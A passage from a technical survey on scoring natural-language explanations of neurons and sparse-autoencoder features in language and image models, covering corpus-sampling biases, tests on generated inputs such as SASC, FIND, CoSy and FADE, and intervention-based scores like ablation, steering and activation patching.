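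Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but adding 1 to every activation of a set of bird-concept neurons made it almost useless for matching the neurons to their concepts, while leaving all the other statistics unchanged. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation instead.

The reason balanced accuracy fails is simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit is active on a share p of inputs and the explanation is perfect. Doubling the number of labels creates false positives on another share p, out of the 1 − p on which the unit is inactive. The false-positive rate becomes p / (1 − p), and balanced accuracy falls by half of that:

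drop = p / [2(1 − p)]

Suppose an explanation marks every input on which a unit is active, plus an equal number on which it is inactive. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 by 0.056 if the unit is active on 10% of inputs, but by only 0.0005 if it is active on 0.1%. F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 in both cases, because precision drops to 0.5 while recall stays at 1.

A test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts has the same problem, even though activating texts are no longer rare in it. The false-positive rate on random negatives doesn't depend on how many activating texts the test includes, so the expected balanced accuracy stays the same. Using F1 wouldn't help either. If a feature fires on 0.1% of texts and its explanation covers twice that many, the explanation wrongly covers only about 0.1 of the 100 random negatives on average, so F1 also stays close to 1. Correlation also depends on the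 sample. It passes when the test includes all inputs, but fails on a sample of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones.

The extra labels test adds labels at random, but real explanations may not be too broad in random ways. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 output units of an image classifier, replacing each unit's class with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of units, compared with none when the extra labels were random. Top-and-random correlation fell for 70%, up from 47%. Random labels thus exaggerate the statistics' weakness, but both statistics still failed to detect many explanations that were too broad.

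In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how well each statistic scored a unit's correct concept above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They used the same image classifier, first with its 1,000 classes as the possible concepts, then with 400 broader categories added, along with units that represented them.

| Statistic | Original classes | With broader categories added |
|---|---|---|
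| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The choice of statistic hardly mattered when the wrong concepts were easy to rule out, but adding broader categories revealed differences between the statistics. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that units with known concepts, which are mostly in the final layer, may differ systematically from hidden-layer units.

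### Correcting for the sample

A test can oversample activating texts and still estimate performance on ordinary text if it weights each text by how common its kind really is. In the base-rate example, suppose the test has 100 texts of each kind, and the scorer flags 90 activating and 5 non-activating ones. Activating texts make up half of the test but only 0.0001 of ordinary text, so each gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Each non-activating text gets a weight of 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2. The corrected precision is

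(90 × 0.0002) / (90 × 0.0002 + 5 × 2) ≈ 0.0018

which is again about one in 550.

This estimate uses unbiased weights but is very unstable. With one false positive instead of five, the corrected precision would be 0.009, and with none it would be 1. A more stable estimate needs a sample with more of the negatives that the scorer is likely to flag, each given a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling. Hard negatives could serve this purpose if the researcher knows each one's probability of being sampled.

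*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method, called importance sampling, to neurons in image models. A cheap image-and-text model first estimated whether each image contained the concept. The method then subtracted the average from both this estimate and the neuron's activation, and favoured images for which the product of the two results was large. The correlation calculation corrected for the uneven sampling. Importance sampling needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach similar accuracy.

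Weighting can't remove the scorer's mistakes, which are a serious problem when a concept is rare. The crowdworkers in that study mislabelled about 13% of images. If a concept appeared in 10 of 10,000 images, they would correctly identify about 9 of the 10 but wrongly mark about 1,300 others as containing it. Even a perfect explanation would appear to have very low precision. The researchers reduced this noise by combining several people's ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present, which cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Language-model scorers also make mistakes, so low precision on ordinary text doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong.

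### One corpus can suggest a false pattern

Weights can correct for how often a kind of text occurs in a corpus, but not for kinds of text that the corpus lacks. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the same neuron can seem to have a different meaning in each corpus. The researchers ran whole sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, recorded the activations of its final layer, and read the sentences that activated each neuron most.

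Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggests a clear explanation that doesn't fit the other two.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four corpora. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in the layer, so a clear pattern in the top sentences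 is not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Sentences with similar content have similar activations, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain a group of related sentences. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so that group differs from one corpus to another. Some annotators were also much quicker than others to see patterns, which contributed to the illusion.

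The neurons still had some meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five levels of activation and counted how often common tokens appeared at each level. Within a single corpus, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs. It did so in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but this is far more than chance would produce.

New test sentences from the same corpus might not reveal the illusion. If an explainer saw only the Quora sentences and wrote "questions about the meaning of songs", the top sentences in another sample of Quora questions would probably fit that explanation too. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several corpora. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that another cause of the illusion is looking only at top activations, which measures only recall. Testing the whole range of activations might therefore expose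 a bad explanation even within one corpus.

Their study used human annotators and BERT neurons, so the size of the effect may differ for SAE features. The corpus also determines which SAE features researchers can test. Paulo and colleagues ran their 131,000-feature Gemma SAE on 10 million tokens from RedPajama, a large collection of web text, and on average 15% of the features in a layer never fired. On the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

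## Testing an explanation on inputs written for it

Researchers who test an explanation on a corpus are limited to the texts in that corpus, but a language model can write new ones. Given the explanation, it writes inputs that should activate the feature if the explanation is true. The researchers then run the subject model on these inputs and measure the feature's activations.

### Ten sentences about "stop"

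The simplest version is EleutherAI's generation scoring. A model writes ten sentences that fit the explanation, and the score is the number that activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this on 300 explanations of features from a GPT-2 SAE, and a significant fraction did not lead to sentences that activated the feature. Either the model wrote poor sentences, or the explanations left out context that the features require to activate.

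The score estimates an explanation's precision but not its recall, because every test sentence is written to fit the explanation. For example, the explanation "stop after don't" would score ten out of ten, the same as the right explanation, even though it misses every case of "won't stop".

Even the precision estimate depends on what the model tends to write. Given the broad explanation "the word stop", it might write ten sentences like "Please don't stop singing". All ten would activate the feature, so the wrong explanation would get a perfect score, and none would test the "won't stop" trigger. If three of the ten were about bus stops instead, the score would drop to seven. EleutherAI notes this weakness. It considered asking for near misses as well, but found that models are not very good at writing texts that almost contain a concept.

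### SASC

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, used written inputs both to choose an explanation and to score it. Their method, SASC (Summarize and Score), works on any function that turns a text into a number, including a neuron whose activations have been averaged over the text. It has four steps:

1. Run every three-word phrase in a corpus through the function.
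2. Take the 50 phrases with the highest values, pick 30 at random, and have GPT-3 summarise them in five candidate explanations.
3. For each candidate, have GPT-3 write 20 sentences, ten related to the explanation and ten unrelated.
4. Run the function on these sentences and keep the candidate with the highest score.

The score is a difference in standard deviations:

score = (mean value on related sentences − mean value on unrelated sentences) / σ

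where σ is the standard deviation of the function's values on the corpus. If the two means are 2.4 and 0.4 and σ is 1.25, the score is 1.6σ.

This unit works well for comparing candidate explanations of one function, but not for comparing functions that fire at different rates. Suppose a function has the same nonzero value on a share p of the corpus and is zero elsewhere. If a share q of the related sentences activate it at that value and no unrelated ones do, the score is q / √[p(1 − p)]. A function that fires on a quarter of the corpus can therefore score at most 2.3σ, while one that fires on one phrase in 10,000 scores 10σ even if nine of the ten related sentences fail to activate it.

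To find out how often SASC explains a function correctly, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial functions around known phrases such as "related to math". Each function returned higher values for texts whose embeddings were closer to the phrase's embedding. They then judged by hand whether SASC's explanation was essentially equivalent to the phrase.

| Setting | SASC | Summary without the scoring step |
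|---|---|---|
| Corpus contains relevant phrases | 88% | 75% |
| Corpus from another dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the values before summarising | 68% | 46% |

The sentences GPT-3 wrote helped SASC choose better explanations, and explanations with higher scores were more often right. Atkinson and Feucht note that the corpora came from the same collection of datasets as the known phrases, which may have inflated the results even when the corpus and the phrase came from different datasets. The functions were also unusually easy to test this way. Almost any sentence about mathematics is close to "related to math", so it matters little which ones GPT-3 writes. The choice of sentences matters more for a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

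Singh and colleagues also compared SASC's explanations of 31 directions in BERT with published human explanations. SASC's explanations scored higher 61% of the time and averaged 1.6σ, compared with 1.0σ for the human ones. However, SASC's explanations had been selected for high scores on this same test, while the human explanations had not been selected this way.

### Functions with a known description

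Artificial functions are useful because nobody knows the true description of most real neurons. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 such functions. Some are equations or operations on strings, such as reversing a word. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by returning a country's capital or responding to words about plants.

The imitation neurons run on Vicuna-13B, an open language model. Given a word and a concept, Vicuna outputs 1 if the two are associated and 0 if not. The neuron's value is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. Across 140 concepts, the average value was 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for words linked to other concepts. The "true" description is therefore a close but inexact account of the neuron's behavior.

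In FIND, a language-model agent chooses inputs to a function, sees the outputs, and revises its description of the function before submitting it. If the agent submits code, the benchmark runs it and compares the results with the real function's. If the agent submits words, a second model reads them along with three input-output pairs, one from the real function and two from other functions, and picks the pair that matches the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

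The best agent did better than methods that could not choose their inputs, but it still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its language model dates from 2023, so that figure is weak evidence about current agents. It is more instructive that descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour but miss local exceptions.

The three-way choice would often miss such errors. Suppose a function returns capitals except for countries in Asia. A description that leaves out the exception is still enough to pick out "Germany → Berlin" from two unrelated pairs. For functions with exceptions, the agent in FIND must also say where the function behaves differently.

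### Generated images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, apply the same test to image networks. An image generator turns the explanation into a set of pictures, and the program records the neuron's activation on each one. It does the same for a control set of natural photographs. CoSy then reports two scores:

- AUC, the AUROC for telling generated images from control images by the neuron's activation.
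- Mean activation difference (MAD), the mean activation on generated images minus the mean on control images, divided by the standard deviation on control images.

MAD is much like SASC's score, except that the control photographs provide both the comparison and the unit.

A network might respond differently to generated pictures because they are artificial. Kopf and colleagues checked this in four image classifiers, using output neurons because their correct labels are known. Generated images of a class activated its neuron slightly more than photographs did, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. For one classifier, ResNet18, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and an average MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for randomly chosen labels.

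That check uses easy cases, because a random class is usually unrelated to the right one. The result therefore doesn't show that CoSy can distinguish "coffee mug" from "cup", but it shows that the generator and the network agree well enough for the test to work at all. *LINE* (2026), a method for explaining vision neurons, still uses CoSy as a benchmark.

In CoSy, each explanation gets its own images. The evaluation of MAIA, an agent that Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024 to run experiments on image networks, pools them. Atkinson and Feucht describe how it compares explanations from MAIA, from the earlier method MILAN and from people:

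1. For each of the three explanations, GPT-4 writes seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones, for a total of 42.
2. For each explanation, another copy of GPT-4 picks from all 42 the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely.
3. The program compares the neuron's average activation on the two sets of images. A good explanation should give a large difference.

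Pooling gives every explanation the same material, but it can make a broad explanation look better. Suppose three models each write seven sentences for a different one of the three explanations of the "stop" feature, and the only sentences that fail to activate it are three about bus stops, written for "the word stop". That explanation scores four out of seven on its own sentences. In the pool, all 21 sentences contain "stop" and so fit the explanation equally well, and 18 of them activate the feature. Seven sentences chosen from the pool would therefore include six that activate it, on average. The narrow explanation still scores seven out of seven, because sentences with "won't stop" can be left out of the seven chosen for it.

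MAIA can also edit an image while forming an explanation and see how the activation changes. The text equivalent would be replacing "don't" with "won't" and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The design is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives its MAIA agent tools for generating and editing images, and has it conclude after 25 rounds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's interface with newer models.

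### FADE's four measures

A low score on written inputs doesn't show whether the description or the feature is at fault. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish the two cases by combining written inputs with natural text and changes to the feature. The framework has four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

**Clarity** is the test on written inputs. A language model writes texts that express the description, with instructions to vary their style, context and length. The program compares the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on ordinary text, and computes

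clarity = |2A − 1|

where A is the AUROC. A chance-level AUROC of 0.5 gives 0. An AUROC of either 1 or 0 gives 1, so a neuron that represents a concept by becoming less active also counts. The comparison texts are natural because a model told to avoid a subject may bring it in anyway. (Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test has a model write both kinds.)

**Responsiveness** uses only natural text. The program takes 500 sentences, 50 with the strongest activations and 450 from across the rest of the range. A language model rates each sentence 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. The program drops the sentences rated 1 and applies the same formula to the others.

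**Purity** uses the same ratings but gives more weight to the strongest activations. It is the average precision. The program ranks the sentences from strongest to weakest activation and, at each sentence with the concept, calculates the share of sentences up to that point that have it. Purity is the average of these shares. It depends on how common the concept is in the sample, which makes it unstable.

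**Faithfulness** tests the feature's effect on the output by steering. The subject model continues 50 texts while the program multiplies the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50. If R is the largest share of continuations with the concept at any factor, and R₀ is the share when the feature is set to zero, then

faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

An increase from 2% to 19% gives 0.17. To save computation, FADE runs this test only if clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5.

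Responsiveness and purity can differ widely on the same sentences. Suppose 10 sentences have the concept and 400 don't. Of the 400, 20 activate the feature more than any of the 10 do, and the other 380 activate it less. The AUROC is 380/400, or 0.95, so responsiveness is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. But the first sentence with the concept ranks 21st by activation, and purity is 0.21. The feature separates the concept from most other text, but its strongest activations are on sentences without the concept.

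### Bad description or bad feature

Puri and colleagues give four examples of how to read the measures together.

| Feature and description | Low measures | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", described as "belt" | Clarity | Description is close but imprecise |
| Description is too broad | Responsiveness and purity | Description |
| Fires on "each" and many unrelated words | Clarity and purity | Feature responds to too much else |
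| Description gives the feature's main concept | Purity | Feature is polysemantic |

Written inputs can expose a flaw in a description that natural text misses, as in the "belt" case. The natural sentences that activate the feature all contain "belt", and few other natural sentences contain the word, so the description scores well on natural text. But a model asked for texts about belts will probably write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature. Clarity would expose "the word stop" in the same way only if the model writes about bus stops.

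Low purity can mean that the feature has several meanings or that the description names only part of one meaning. Puri and colleagues allow a description to list unrelated concepts as long as it covers everything the feature responds to, so one way to check is to add the missing concepts and measure purity again. If purity rises, the incomplete description caused at least part of the low purity.

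A narrow description can also pass every test of the feature's inputs. In the earlier set of twenty texts, six contain "don't stop" and four contain "won't stop". If both phrases activate the feature equally, the purity of "stop after don't" is 0.6. But if "won't stop" always activates it less, as in the ten-token example, purity, responsiveness and clarity are all 1.0, because every text the description misses ranks below the ones it covers.

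### What FADE found

Puri and colleagues tested about 1,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B or its SAEs, using GPT-4o mini to write and rate the texts. The table gives average scores for their own descriptions and Neuronpedia's.

| Features and descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, own | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, own | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
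| SAE with 65,000 features, own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

SAE features have higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. The higher purity is expected if each feature has fewer meanings. Many features show the "belt" pattern, in which the description is close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce activating texts. Clarity is lower still in the larger SAE. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features are more finely divided and so harder to describe.

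The researchers' descriptions scored higher than Neuronpedia's on the three input measures, but they had used FADE to improve their explainer's prompts, which probably gave their descriptions some advantage. The most faithful descriptions were lists of the ten words that a feature promotes most. In that comparison, the lists averaged 0.29 on faithfulness, against 0.21 for the researchers' descriptions, but only 0.38 on clarity.

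Puri and colleagues also used FADE to check simulation scores. The 10% of Transluce's Llama neuron descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Selecting by simulation score alone therefore did little to find descriptions that cover everything a neuron responds to.

### Using counterexamples to revise an explanation

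Inputs written to fit an explanation can show that it is too broad, because some of them may fail to activate the feature. They can't show that it is too narrow, which would require a text that activates the feature without fitting the explanation.

OpenAI's 2023 revision step had GPT-4 generate counterexamples. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into an agent for SAE features that proposes several explanations at once, designs experiments to test them, and refines them using the results. A test written for one explanation can then reveal a trigger that another missed.

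*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* combines revision with a similarity-based search for hard negatives, which makes wrong explanations easier to falsify. Its explainer then refines the explanation step by step along a tree and writes it as a set of components instead of a single phrase. Both changes improved the explanations.

A later study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to write the counterexamples. It tested features that seemed to represent reasoning because they fired much more on step-by-step solutions than on other text, taking the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

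They first inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into text that involved no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features they analysed, a language model wrote both kinds of counterexample. It wrote text that had the style of a reasoning trace but no reasoning, such as a complaint that began "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". It also paraphrased real reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature no longer fired. No feature passed all the tests.

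This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for these features, but the standard was strict. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest effect of any insertion method, and required the feature to stay active when the reasoning was reworded. A search that continues until it finds a counterexample could probably refute most short labels, including useful ones, so the share of attempts that produce a counterexample is more informative than a single counterexample. Once a counterexample has been used to correct an explanation, it can't serve as an independent test of the new version.

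## Scoring what a feature does to the output

Showing what a feature does once it is active requires an intervention, which means changing the feature's value while the subject model runs. Counterexamples don't show this, though they can refute a claim about which texts activate the feature. OpenAI's ablation score and FADE's faithfulness measure both rely on interventions.

### Switching off, steering and swapping

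Suppose an SAE feature has activation f and direction d at some token, and x is the full list of activations there. Changing the feature's value to f′ gives

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d

Everything else in x stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend this form because replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the SAE's errors.

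Ablation switches the feature off by setting f′ to zero. If a behaviour then disappears, the feature was necessary for it, at least on the texts tested. Zero is a natural "off" value for an SAE feature because the feature is inactive on nearly all text. It is more arbitrary for a neuron, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and many researchers use the neuron's mean activation instead.

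Steering raises f′ above its normal value. If the model then starts writing about bridges, raising the feature is enough to cause this in that context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that steering may bypass the computation that normally activates the feature.

Swapping, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, replaces a feature's value on one input with its value on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of the swap matters. Copying a value from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The opposite swap tests whether the behaviour depends on the original value.

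### What correlation leaves open

A feature can be active whenever a concept appears and still have no effect on what the model says about it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had ranked 39 features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

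They also prove a more general result: if an edit produces activations that ordinary texts don't, no correlation computed from those texts can determine the size of its effect on the model's output, or even whether it raises or lowers the output. Ordinary texts show the output only for the activations they produce, so two models could give the same output on every such text and still respond differently to the edit.

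Researchers can get the missing information from the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each activation. For single-feature ablations that had some effect, Guo and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases using gradients, but in only 17–35% using a linear fit to ordinary texts. The fit did worse than chance, probably because it often predicted no change. It used only the feature's activation at the last token, and a feature can also affect the output through earlier tokens.

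Interventions can also mislead. Suppose x has two entries. The first is 1 when a text mentions some concept and 0 otherwise, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but changing it would change the output. The value of x along the diagonal direction, d = (0.71, 0.71), tracks the concept. Swapping that value from a text with the concept into one without it changes x from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes, but only because the swap activates a pathway that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion and argues that directions that produce it are likely to exist in large networks.

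Ablation can fail in the opposite way, when another pathway compensates for the removed feature and hides the role it normally plays. A successful edit is therefore good evidence of what the edit does, but weaker evidence of how the unedited model works.

### An audit of GPT-4's most confident explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons both with and without interventions. In the tests without interventions, which the researchers call the observational mode, an explanation stands for a set of strings, and the neuron should fire on exactly those strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001" and so on, and also "the year before 2002". The full set is infinite, so a test uses a finite sample.

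The researchers randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. To test an explanation's precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and write a sentence around each one. Sentences that failed to activate the neuron lowered the explanation's precision. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the explanation. Strings that didn't fit lowered its recall.

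Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles poorly because it processes text as tokens instead of letters, so the researchers used a simple program to check those cases. They also removed sentences where the explanation was too ambiguous to apply.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones contained information. But about a third of the sentences that should have activated a neuron did not. Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score did not predict which explanations were better, and its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because the scores all fell in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1.

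The test is stricter than OpenAI's in that it counts any activation above zero as firing. Some of the errors may therefore involve weak activations that would barely affect the simulation score.

Others are plainly errors in the explanation. One neuron was described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it responded about as strongly to big and major ones. Another was explained as "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to fire on days without "on" before them. In at least 6 of 100 explanations the researchers inspected, the neuron fired on the opposite of the stated concept. More often, it fired on an unrelated but coherent concept, as a polysemantic neuron would.

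The researchers also tested whether groups of neurons matched an explanation better than single neurons. They trained a probe, which compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activations with a cutoff, to recognise strings that fit the explanation. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Neurons in the group | Chosen at random | Chosen for similar explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
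| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

A random group of 16 neurons did almost as well as 16 chosen by their explanations. Information about a concept seems to be spread so widely through a layer that a good explanation of one neuron helps little in finding that information.

### Swapping neurons between prompts

In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses a neuron to represent the concept in its explanation. The test needs a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is". It then has three steps:

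1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, such as "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year for this task.

The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the answer changes to the source prompt's answer. The researchers wrote two tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. Other tasks included giving a country's capital and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Each task had 256 prompt pairs.

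A single neuron was unlikely to carry a whole concept, so the researchers swapped groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in each layer, or in several layers together, by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. For comparison, they swapped random groups of the same size, and groups of neurons that were highly active on the concept's words and less active on the other words in the test prompts.

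On most tasks, editing neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as editing random ones. Only the neurons chosen for numbers did better, and even they fell far short of those chosen by activation. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

The successful groups were chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Correlation can therefore help identify causes, at least for large groups of neurons close to the input, where swapping enough of them is probably close to swapping the word itself. The comparison also favoured these groups because the researchers chose them using the test prompts, while GPT-4's confidence came from ten unrelated excerpts. The result is better evidence that the explanations pick out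 the wrong neurons than that activations carry no information about causes.

### The intervention score

Huang and colleagues' swaps need a suitable task for every concept, which is impractical for millions of features. Paulo and colleagues developed an intervention score that works with any explanation. A scorer reads text that the subject model wrote while the feature was steered, and the score measures how much more probable the explanation becomes than it is after ordinary text:

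S = E[log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

Here z is the explanation, p is the probability that the scorer gives to the words of z, and E averages over prompts and the texts generated from them.

For each feature, the researchers sampled 40 prompts of up to 64 tokens from web text, covering the range of activation strengths, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fired. They gave ten prompts to the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, with a list of the next tokens whose probability rose most when the feature was steered. Gemma 2 9B continued each of the other 30 prompts twice, for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature steered. The researchers then gave the scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, each text followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and recorded the probability it assigned to the explanation as the next words.

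The table shows a made-up case with two prompts, for a feature that promotes words about reputation. The log probabilities use natural logarithms.

| Explanation | Prompt | After steered text | After ordinary text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reputation" | 1 | −8.0 | −12.5 | +4.5 |
| "reputation" | 2 | −10.0 | −11.5 | +1.5 |
| "punctuation" | 1 | −9.0 | −9.2 | +0.2 |
| "punctuation" | 2 | −9.4 | −9.0 | −0.4 |

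The score for "reputation" is (4.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 3.0, so steering makes the explanation about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). The score for "punctuation" is −0.1.

The subtraction matters because some explanations are fairly probable after any text. The values for steered text alone average −9.0 for "reputation" and −9.2 for "punctuation", so the two explanations seem almost equally good, and "punctuation" scores higher on prompt 2. Subtracting the values for ordinary text widens the gap between the averages from 0.2 to 3.1.

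Unlike a detection score, S has no fixed maximum. The log probability of "reputation" averages -12 after ordinary text and can't exceed zero, so its score can be at most 12. A long or unusual explanation starts with a lower log probability and can rise further, which makes scores hard to compare between explanations of very different lengths.

The choice of prompts also affects the score. Each prompt ends where the feature is active, so the text the model writes without steering may already show the feature's effect. If a reputation feature fires just before the model would write "reputation" on its own, steering changes the output little. The score therefore measures the effect of raising the feature further rather than its whole contribution.

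### Keeping the strength fixed

Steering a model hard enough along almost any direction makes it repeat the same few tokens whatever the prompt. If strong steering on a feature makes Gemma write "the the the", the explanation "the word 'the'" will score very well, even though the feature may not have that role at normal strength. If one feature is steered hard and another gently, the difference between their scores would mostly reflect the difference in steering strength.

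Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, which they define by the change in the model's output. For each prompt, they compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the normal next-token probabilities p and the steered ones q,

KL = Σ p(t) ln[p(t) / q(t)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens t. The strength is the average over prompts. If steering raises the combined probability of reputation words from 0.1 to 0.4, and leaves the proportions within each group of words unchanged, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. Raising it to 0.9 gives about 1.76. For each feature, a program searches for the amount of steering that brings the average to within about 10% of a target.

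Equal divergence doesn't guarantee equally natural text. An average divergence of 0.5 could mean a moderate change on every prompt, or a drastic change on a few and none on the rest. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead limits incoherence directly, by using the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the output is incoherent.

A feature's effect can also change in kind as steering strength increases. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in a small Qwen model that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer, but with strong positive steering, none did. At about half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers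 were fully coherent. A label that scores well at one strength could therefore fail at another, which is a good reason to report scores at several strengths.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) combine both precautions. They generate text at four steering strengths, set by KL divergence. They then give a judge model the explanation and three sets of texts, one from steering the explained feature and two from steering random features, and ask it to pick the set that matches the explanation. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Because all three sets come from steered models, the judge can't succeed just by spotting odd text.

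### Random features and shuffled explanations

Paulo and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they replaced the trained SAE with one made of 131,072 random directions and counted the 50 most active on each token as firing. If steering in any direction produced easy-to-explain text, these random features would score as well as the trained ones. In the second, they kept the trained features but shuffled the explanations among them. If steered text made every explanation more probable, the shuffled explanations would also score well.

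The real features and explanations scored higher than both controls, especially with stronger steering. Scores were low in early layers and generally rose in later ones, probably because later features are closer to the output. Random features remained hard to explain even in late layers, so being close to the output isn't enough to make a feature explainable. On average, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores.

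A fully random SAE is an easy control to beat, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs in which only the directions or the activation patterns were random and training could adjust the rest. These scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, about the same as fully trained SAEs, which scored 0.72. That test differs from Paulo and colleagues', but the result suggests that beating a fully random SAE doesn't show that training has found the right features.

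### Is English precise enough?

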